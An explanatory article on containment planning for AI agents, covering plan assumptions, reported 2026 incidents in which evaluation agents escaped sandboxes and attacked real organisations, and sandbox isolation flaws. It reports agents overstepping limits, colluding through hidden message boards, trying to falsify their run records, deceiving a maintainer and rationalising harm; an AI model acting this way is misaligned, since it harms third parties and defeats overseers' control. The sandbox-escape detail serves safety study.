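# Assumptions and failure modes in containment planning for advanced AI systems

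## What a containment plan is and what it takes for granted

Containment, in AI safety, means keeping an AI system's effects inside a chosen boundary, whatever the system tries to do. The boundary might enclose one program, one computer or a company's internal network. A containment plan sets out where the boundary is, which controls enforce it, who is responsible for those controls, and what those people will do if the boundary fails. Developers need such plans mostly for agents, which are AI models run in a loop so that they can use tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. An agent can change files and log in to other machines by itself, while a chatbot's words have little effect until somebody acts on them. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the risk became real in 2026, when agents inside OpenAI's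 training and testing systems got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Every containment plan depends on assumptions, which are statements that must be true for the plan to work but that its controls do not make true. For example, a plan that uses a lock on the server room as a control may depend on the assumption that nobody lends out the key. Posting a guard at the door would replace that assumption with another, that the guard is attentive. A failure mode is a specific way in which a control or an assumption can fail, such as the lock jamming open or an engineer lending the key to a visitor.

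### Three uses of containment

Most of the early literature is about containing a system while it is being tested. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability. The paper gives containment two jobs: stopping the system from tampering with its environment without authorization, and keeping researchers' observations of the system trustworthy. The second job is easy to forget, but a system that never leaves its machine can still defeat the test by rewriting its own log files.

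A deployed system is harder to contain because its work requires it to act on the outside world. A bookkeeping agent is useless without access to the bank, for example, so its operator has to allow some actions and block others. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) addresses this case by applying mathematical proof to the layer of ordinary software that carries an agent's requests to the outside world, rather than to the model itself.

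The remaining use of containment comes after a loss of control, when an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Responders then have to contain a system that is already running, perhaps in several copies, on machines that may belong to other people. Because they cannot choose the hardware or the permissions in advance, their plan depends on finding the copies and getting others to cooperate.

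AI companies often use "containment" in a different sense. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades developers' published safety policies, describes containment measures as "largely information security measures" that control who has access to a model, and adds containing an agent for loss-of-control risks. The same control can serve both purposes, but preventing theft assumes an adversary outside the system, while containing an agent assumes one already active inside it. The assumptions behind a control also can't be listed until someone has specified the control, and the review gave Anthropic's policy only half marks for precision because the measures then covering the company's latest models read more like goals and examples than definitions.

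Alignment tries to give a system the right goals, while containment tries to restrict the system whatever its goals are. A perfectly aligned system would not need containment. Moon and Varshney compare containment to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control is lost, so that safety does not depend on the reactor working properly. Few people think containment can permanently replace alignment. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) call it "not a long-term solution". They want it to provide an environment in which researchers can develop systems that learn human values and accept correction, because they expect developers to get those properties wrong on the first try.

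### From confined programs to contained AI

The idea of confining a program is older than the worry about AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure it won't pass the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent this, but Lampson called that rule "quite impractical", because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak something. The workable version lets a confined program call other programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts.

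That relaxation brought in several assumptions. The customer must trust the supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs everything else and so cannot itself be confined. The program must be memoryless, carrying nothing from one call to the next. The designer must also have found every channel, which is any path, intended or not, by which information or effects can cross the boundary. Lampson classified the channels he could think of but conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. He also assumed, at the start of the note, that engineers already knew how to solve "well enough" the neighbouring problem of running an untrustworthy program without letting it touch what it should not. For agents, that problem is most of the difficulty. The assumption of memorylessness also usually fails for agents on long tasks, because they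 keep notes and files.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", a hypothetical superintelligence kept in isolation and able to act on the world only by answering questions. They found considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design. The proposal assumes that the answers are the AI's only way to affect the outside world and that people can read them safely. The second assumption is more troublesome, because an oracle is useful only if people act on its answers, and those answers could manipulate them.

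In 2016, Babcock and colleagues treated containment as an engineering problem rather than a philosophical one. They describe an AGI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. It exploits bugs in the game, as human players do, then a flaw in the software that imitates the game console, and finally runs its own code on the server, because each step raises the score. It needs no hostility to people, or even any knowledge of them, to do this. They required a container to block unintended channels, protect logs, support reliable shutdown checks, allow exact repetition of a run, reset the hardware completely and keep simultaneous tests apart. They recognized that no existing tool did all this and proposed layering imperfect ones.

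The paper also acknowledges that its approach is circular. Developers are supposed to choose how strict the container should be based on the system's intelligence, but they learn how intelligent it is by testing it, and the test may not be safe. The paper therefore says a container should stay secure even if the system turns out to be much more capable than expected. This requirement is sound, but designers can hardly check whether a container meets it.

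The 2017 guidelines put more weight on cost. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and software sandboxes (computing environments meant to be cut off from other systems). Medium containment adds modest costs. Heavy containment aims for strong theoretical reasons to believe that the system cannot get around it, for instance by limiting the system's output to a few yes-or-no answers. Babcock and colleagues doubted that competing developers would accept heavy containment. They also assumed that researchers control all the information the system learns from, and that only a very small number of carefully screened people need to deal with it directly. Both assumptions now look dated. Developers train models on a large part of the public web, which includes books on psychology and manuals for security software, and more than a billion people use the results.

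### The logical form of a plan

Stripped of detail, every one of these proposals makes a conditional claim:

If A1 and A2 and … and An are all true, then the boundary holds.

If one of a containment plan's assumptions is false, the plan's argument that the boundary holds fails. The system may still stay contained, either because it never tries to get out or because another layer stops it.

Moon and Varshney's work is an unusually clear example of this form. They prove that every action their software layer emits obeys a stated policy, given two premises: an abstract model of the layer is safe for any sequence of requests, and each step of the real layer matches a step of the model. A computer program checks the proofs of both premises, so neither is an assumption in the sense used here. To extend the result from the software to the deployed agent, they must also assume, without proof, "effect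 exclusivity", meaning that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through that layer. A bug in the operating system or the hardware could make this false, and they say that other safeguards must deal with such bugs.

### An agent on a rented server

Most plans are much more ordinary. Suppose a small company wants to know whether an agent can fix bugs in an old billing program. It rents a cloud server and sets up a sandbox there with a copy of the program and some made-up customer records. The agent may connect only to the AI model, which runs on the model developer's computers, and to a store of software packages that the repairs may need. An engineer gets an alert if the agent tries to connect anywhere else, and can stop the run. Afterwards the team wipes the server. The plan assumes at least the following.

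- Hardware
  - A1: The provider's software keeps this server separate from other customers' servers on the same physical machine.
  - A2: Wiping the server removes everything the agent left there.
- Access
  - A3: The passwords in the sandbox open the copied program and nothing else.
  - A4: The agent's account cannot change the rules that limit its connections.
- Communication
  - A5: The package store delivers packages and carries nothing out.
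- People
  - A6: The engineer reads an alert within minutes and has the authority to act on it.
  - A7: No colleague opens an extra connection to get round a technical problem.
- Capability and intent
  - A8: The agent cannot find and use an unknown flaw in the sandbox during a run.
  - A9: The agent works on the billing program and does not look for some other way to pass the test.

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues cited the concern behind A7 as a reason to doubt air gaps, which are supposed to leave a machine with no network connection to the outside.

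The last two assumptions affect all the technical ones. Whether the provider's software "keeps this server separate" depends on which model is trying to get past it. If a much stronger model replaces the current one, A1, A4 and A5 may all become false even if the server is unchanged. The team also has the least evidence for the last two assumptions, since the purpose of the exercise is to measure the agent. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, described the same difficulty with its own sandboxes, saying it is hard to predict which tools a model will need in a test, how proficient it will be, and whether it will pursue goals of its own. A9 is the first assumption to remove, because a plan that needs it is in effect relying on alignment. AISI seems to have reached this view after an agent in one of its tests left material on the code-sharing site GitHub. SecurityBrief UK reported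 in August 2026 that AISI had begun reviewing its tests so that containment would not depend on a model choosing not to test its limits.

If the team is 95% sure of each of the nine assumptions and they are independent, the chance that all nine are true is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63%. If they are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 55%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if all nine always fail together. Layers can improve the odds, because a second barrier may hold when the first fails. Two barriers that each hold 90% of the time will both fail in 1% of cases if they are independent, but in 10% if the same flaw defeats both.

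This arithmetic shows that long lists are fragile, but it is a poor way to certify a plan. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) reports that Boeing estimated one battery problem on the 787 per ten million flight hours, and two occurred in the first 52,000. Leveson recommends that planners ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime and, if it could, keep monitoring it. This approach probably suits AI agents better than a numerical estimate, because they have a short history and their abilities keep changing.

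### False at the start, false later, or never written down

Leveson separates assumptions that were incorrect originally from those that become incorrect over time. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig belongs to the first group. Its safety argument treated its redundant units as independent, but they shared a failure mode. In the billing example, A3 would be false from the start if whoever copied the program also copied a settings file containing a working password. Checking before the first run can catch this sort of error, but that helps only if the result reaches the people who decide. Leveson notes that engineers had disproved the independence of the space shuttle Challenger's O-ring seals years before its last flight, but the correction never entered the database at the centre where managers made the launch decision.

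An assumption can pass the first check and become false later. The design of the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal relied on refrigeration to keep a toxic chemical cool. Staff turned the refrigeration off, most likely to save money, and raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, which also removed the warning. In 1984, the plant released toxic gas in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. For the billing team, the most likely change is a new model. A8 might be reasonable for the agent they tested in March and wrong for the one that replaces it in June, even though the plan stays the same.

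If a written assumption turns out to be false, the plan's claim still stands, because it was only that the boundary would hold if A1 to A9 were true. But if the plan also depends on a tenth assumption that nobody listed, A1 to A9 can all be true and the boundary can still fail, which makes the claim itself wrong. Dewar (2002), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book on a method first built for US Army planners, calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success rests heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could overturn it. The dangerous assumptions are load-bearing, vulnerable and implicit. Dewar gives the example of a carefully planned romantic dinner at a seafood restaurant with a guest who turns out to be allergic to seafood. One question beforehand would have prevented this, but the planner did not know to ask it.

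In the billing example, the assumption missing from the plan might be that only one copy of the agent runs at a time. Nobody wrote it down because there was only one copy on the first day. Then a colleague in a hurry starts forty, all using the same package store, and the single engineer who could read one agent's alerts within minutes has to read alerts from forty. Stated assumptions can get lost too. Dewar describes organisations that state an assumption openly, succeed with the plan, and let the assumption become part of standard procedure until everyone accepts it and nobody can challenge it.

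## The 2026 incidents in which AI tests reached real systems

Between January and July 2026, agents in tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted against real people and organisations outside the tests. The tests all measured how well a model can hack. The testers had each made a false assumption about the test environment or the model, and learned how much it mattered only after agents had gone beyond the exercise.

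### Testing with the safeguards off

A model on general release usually runs behind classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. If a model did badly on a hacking test with the classifiers on, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill or the classifiers had blocked it. They need to know, because somebody may later find a way around the classifiers. In its 26 August 2026 technical report, OpenAI explains that it turns the classifiers off to estimate a model's maximum ability, so that it can design suitable safeguards before release. Developers also let AISI turn off the classifiers on their models, and AISI's *Incident Report* gives much the same explanation.

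Developers differ in how many safeguards they remove for testing. In the tests that went wrong, Anthropic removed the classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept the models' safety training. OpenAI's models also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that its products have. In both cases, containment has to make up for the missing safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such testing as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

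Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which human security specialists also train on. The testers hide a piece of secret data, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network and ask the agent to break in and retrieve it. The scenario is fictional (in one of Anthropic's, the model plays an employee attacking a made-up company from inside), and the testers prescribe no method because finding one is part of the test. ExploitGym, the benchmark in OpenAI's case, has 898 related tasks. In each, the agent is given a known software weakness and must produce a flag to prove that it has exploited it.

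In these exercises, testers instruct the agent to do what the container has to prevent. They also deliberately add realistic details, which make the exercise harder to distinguish from the real world. An agent that finds a real company's website during an exercise already has instructions to attack something, and the site may look no more real than the simulated targets.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

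OpenAI's plan gave each run its own sandbox, with no direct connection to the internet and no connection to other runs. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these without an internet connection, from an internal service that ran on a commercial product called Artifactory. The plan therefore relied, on a much larger scale, on assumption A5 of the billing example, that the package store delivers packages and carries nothing out. But many runs used the same service with the same login, and Artifactory apparently isn't designed to keep its users' activity apart, so the service connected the runs to each other.

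The first signs came during training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, and left a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the service asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. The next day, others began finding such notes and adding their own, and the notes came to serve as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around then, an internal OpenAI team saw both the message board activity and forbidden internet connections.

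On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation and its improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The run continued until 4 July, when the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable. The people investigating the outage found that the agents controlled the service. They took it offline, withdrew the shared login from new runs and reported the flaw to the product's developer. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

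The repair closed the known holes, but the runs still shared a package service. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and others had set up a new message board by a different method. Many of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Part of that training took place while the earlier message board and internet access were available.

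The agents turned to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host material related to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's production systems, starting with login credentials that some of its users had exposed publicly. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's forensic count of roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

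Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data had been affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents moving through OpenAI's own infrastructure, activity that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders following up that alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server, so the link would probably have emerged eventually. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and soon afterwards shut down the family of research models involved.

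Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises with access to part of the evidence, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never took part.

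The agents that did take part mostly had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The planners had also assumed, without listing the assumption, that each task could be completed legitimately.

The two reports differ on why the agents accessed Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce correct flags, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented that check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without accessing Hugging Face. The investigators also found that agents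 had researched ways to falsify the records of their own runs, with limited success.

OpenAI calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. The combination may well be rare, but evidence in the same report suggests the behavior was less unusual than "outlier" implies. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by going outside their intended tools, and in one training run this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

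### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic's tests took place in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. The exercises were meant to be offline, and Anthropic's prompts told the models they had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet throughout, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew this until OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests the same day, and on 30 July published an account of three incidents in six runs. In August, a fourth incident was found in records the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs.

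The fourth incident, which was the earliest, happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. Claude Opus 4.7 was given an exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real company, took login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that the model also deleted records. An internal research model that could not reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

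In the incident that Anthropic now finds most worrying, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Anthropic had reached two affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

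In July, Anthropic argued that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools). The company explained that it had told the models they were offline and asked them to break into something, so they assumed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself.

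Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now described two kinds of misalignment. Biased reasoning means interpreting the evidence in whatever way lets the model carry on, and recklessness means being willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims in July based on the models' written reasoning, which it had treated as a reliable guide to what they believed.

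Several findings led to the change. During its run, Mythos 5 had more than once responded to signs of the real internet by writing that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. When researchers restarted it from points in the record and made the evidence of reality clearer, it mentioned possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown single results from the run without the preceding context, were much more likely to judge that the results came from a real system. However, those copies presumably didn't see the false statement in Anthropic's prompt that there was no internet access, which could explain some of the difference.

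Opus 4.7 had recognized that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

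The company still considers the operational explanation partly correct. It believes that none of the four incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment, and it found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide their actions. It could not identify a single root cause in training.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR had published no findings from it by early December 2026. METR's October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate from that investigation. It assessed a different document and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of it. The revised reading of the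 incidents is therefore still a self-assessment, though it is somewhat more credible because it makes Anthropic's models look worse than the original reading did.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The connection in Irregular's environments was accidental, whereas AISI had opened one on purpose so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also draws this contrast. AISI used sandboxes to separate the agents from its own systems, but it did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The plan therefore depended on the models' good behaviour, much as the billing company's plan does in A9.

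Seven models attempted the exercise in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also sent harmful files and messages to real people. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Here too, supposedly separate runs influenced each other, this time through a public website.

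The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases only narrowly avoided harm and depended on outsiders being vigilant.

Containment failed because the plan put a barrier around AISI's internal systems but no comparable one between the agents and everyone else. The barrier around the internal systems held, and no agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to.

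AISI discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

AISI gives several causes. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the prompt mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI also says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

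Anthropic's assessment of the UK AISI incident became harsher over time, as it had with the company's own incidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes its first response, in August, which called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". On 23 October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which attributes out-of-scope actions to Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company judged the behaviour severe, involving both overreach and dishonesty.

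AISI released its own investigation the same day. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model into simulated versions of the exercise. It often reasoned that its human targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

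### Google

Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations in May. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reconstructs the case from reports by Reuters and the Guardian, since Google has published no technical account. The environment was supposed to be closed but had an internet connection. As in the Opus 4.7 case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company. Gemini got into one organisation by guessing a password and into the other two with credentials it found in public repositories.

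Google told reporters that the model had believed the sites were in scope, that it stopped in all three cases, and that the organisations had been notified. The company reportedly made no announcement at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage, and the case became public only in September. Stopping is good behaviour, but in each case Gemini stopped only after it had gained access. Anthropic's experience also gives reason to be cautious about what the model "believed", at least until someone outside Google has seen the records.

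### Faulty environments or faulty models

| Case | What the testers assumed | What was true | Who gives the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Runs could reach neither the internet nor each other | Runs shared a package service that gave them a way to do both | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues for part of July |
| Anthropic with Irregular, from January | The exercises were offline | The machines had a live internet connection | Anthropic |
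| AISI, 25 to 28 July | Agents with open internet access would stay within the exercise | In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against outsiders | AISI; Anthropic on its own model |
| Google with Irregular, May | The environment was closed | It had an internet connection | Google's and Irregular's statements to the press, as collected by Raftari |

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI was not obliged to publish as much detail as it did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company still did not disclose some matters.

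The report by Wijk and colleagues is the most independent account of the OpenAI case. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but they acknowledge limits to their work. They focused on the week of 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier signals from training or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

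The case for blaming the test environments is strongest for the incidents involving Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's four incidents are one problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. Google's case fits the same pattern. Running the tests on offline machines would have prevented all of these incidents, whatever the models were like. Impossible tasks at OpenAI and mistaken prompts at AISI also contributed to the incidents there.

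In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and harness of its ordinary product. This is the company's own preliminary result, but it suggests that testers could reduce the risk substantially without restoring the classifiers.

Bad environments explain the other two cases less well. OpenAI's agents had to break through several controls. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. At AISI, the internet connection was set up as planned.

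AISI's figures also come closest to a comparison of different models under similar conditions. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. If the environment alone caused this behavior, the rates should be closer together. The comparison is rough, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, and some of the other models may have lacked the skill to go out of bounds rather than the inclination. Even so, the gap is hard to explain without some difference between the models.

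Signs of such behaviour had appeared earlier. The Decoder reports that in May 2026, before any of these incidents became public, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

On balance, the environment explains why the agents could reach outsiders, and the models' behaviour explains much of what they did once they could, though the weight of each varies by case. The operational reading fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, because it responded to clues about authorization, and may fit Gemini, about which little is known. It fits Mythos 5 and OpenAI's research model poorly. How far the agents understood what they were doing remains uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation.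 Otherwise, an unsupported claim of this kind could excuse almost anything a model does in a test.

Whichever reading is right, test environments have to contain the model without relying on its good behaviour, as AISI (2026) reaffirmed in October. Which reading is right matters more for deployed agents than for agents in tests, because testers can disconnect a capture-the-flag exercise from the internet, but operators often can't disconnect a deployed agent.

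## Assumptions about hardware and isolation

The barrier between AISI's sandboxes and its own systems held in July, but it also rests on assumptions. In 2026, researchers showed that several assumptions of this kind were false.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the tools a model can use, limits on its network connections, and protection of the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. Assumptions about hardware mostly concern the host. Security engineers find these assumptions by listing a barrier's trusted computing base, which is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. A component belongs on the list if its failure would invalidate the claim, whether or not anyone has a good reason to trust it.

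### The isolation ladder

Isolation comes in roughly five degrees, which a plan can combine. The kernel in the table is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices. A hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

| Isolation | What it separates | What the agent still shares | Trusted computing base | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
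| Separate process | The agent's memory from other programs' memory | The operating system, plus any files and connections that the rules allow | Kernel, processor | Very low |
| Container | The agent's view of files, programs and network | The host's kernel | Kernel, container software, processor | Low, with some setup |
| Virtual machine | The agent's whole operating system | The physical machine | Hypervisor, host kernel, processor | Slower start, more memory |
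| Dedicated machine | The hardware from other customers' work | The network, the building and the administrators | Processor, firmware, management systems | Higher price, idle capacity |
| Air gap | The machine from every network | People, and whatever they carry in or out | All of the machine, plus the people and their procedures | No online services, slow updates |

Lighter forms of isolation are popular because they are convenient. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) confines an agent's code at the process level. The kernel enforces fixed rules about files and connections, and a small supervisor program decides cases that depend on what is happening at runtime. This avoids the privileges, setup and startup delay that come with containers and virtual machines. Convenience matters because even free sandboxes go unused. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for Macs, reports anecdotally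 that most people who use coding agents run them without a sandbox.

Containers share the host machine's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) considers an ordinary container too weak for agents that run code they generate, because a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape. One remedy is gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's requests, so the agent's code reaches much less of the host's kernel. In the healthcare system that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Programs that make many requests to the kernel slow down more.

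A virtual machine has its own kernel, and AISI provides virtual machines for its high-risk tests. Virtual machines used to be slow to start, but Firecracker, a stripped-down design, starts one in a few hundred milliseconds. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), that is fast enough to give every job a new machine.

Sandbox products of the same type can differ a lot, so a plan that specifies only "virtual machines" leaves out important details. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counted how many of 14 kernel features linked to past break-ins were reachable from inside five products. The count was 5 for gVisor, 11 for a container product, and 7, 11 and 12 for three virtual machine products. These counts don't rank the products by safety, because a reachable feature may not be exploitable, and in a virtual machine the reachable kernel may be the sandbox's own rather than the host's.

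Renting a dedicated machine would remove the billing company's assumption A1, that the provider keeps its customers apart. It would not settle A2, that wiping the server removes everything, because firmware (software built into a machine's components) can survive a disk wipe. A company that rents a dedicated machine may also divide it among its own customers. The cloud company Vercel, for example, runs its sandboxes on whole machines from Amazon, but several customers' sandboxes can share each one.

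The list should also include software that helps the agent work. Docker's sandboxes run agents in small virtual machines, but certain local tool servers run on the host, and the agent can call them from inside the sandbox. Docker therefore tells users to treat those servers as trusted.

### Copy Fail and the layers beneath

Every barrier depends on the layers below it. The kernel keeps containers apart, the hypervisor and the host's kernel keep virtual machines apart, and the processor enforces the memory limits they set. A flaw in a lower layer can therefore defeat a barrier that has no flaw of its own.

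Copy Fail, a flaw of this kind in the Linux kernel, let any ordinary user of a machine become its administrator and could also be used to escape from a container. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) dates it to kernels released since 2017. A researcher at the security company Theori found it with the help of an AI tool, and it became public on 29 April 2026. Moon and Varshney note that it was latent "for nearly a decade" and use it to illustrate the limits of their own proof, which covers software running on a sandbox, kernel and hardware that engineers have only audited. Throughout those years, a plan that relied on the kernel to keep containers apart made a false assumption that its planners had no particular reason to suspect.

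Operators commonly check files on disk for tampering as a backup safeguard, but Copy Fail's changes existed only in memory, so this check would also have missed them.

Copy Fail's effect on companies that sell sandboxes for agents depended on how they isolated those sandboxes. Daytona (2026) reported that some of its hosts were still running an affected kernel and that it fixed them all within 12 hours of the disclosure. E2B reported that it was unaffected because each of its sandboxes has its own kernel. These are the companies' own statements, but CERT/CC agrees that attackers could not use Copy Fail to escape directly from a virtual machine.

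That is still a strong argument for virtual machines, but other flaws disclosed that year weakened it. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published three weeks before Copy Fail, disclosed a flaw in Firecracker. In August, a researcher published a way for the administrator of a virtual machine to take over its host through KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. According to Fikar's *Zapscape*, the flaw had been in the code since 2020. Two more flaws in KVM followed in September and November.

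The October case is the most instructive. Vercel had offered up to $1 million in rewards to anyone who could break its sandboxes. Vercel (2026) explained that it assumed customers' code was fully hostile and ran it in a container inside a virtual machine, two layers away from the host. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researcher Paulos Yibelo read some of the host's memory from inside a live sandbox and took control of a host in a laboratory copy of the system. The flaw was in the networking code of the host's kernel, beneath both layers. The virtual machine's barrier was sound, and Yibelo's company found no mistake in Vercel's configuration. Vercel said nobody had demonstrated access to a customer's files or secrets.

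Yibelo's main research tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in AISI's July tests. People directed the work and checked the results over long sessions, so it doesn't show an agent escaping by itself. But it does make it harder to assume that an agent built on a model of that strength can't find and use an unknown flaw in the sandbox (A8).

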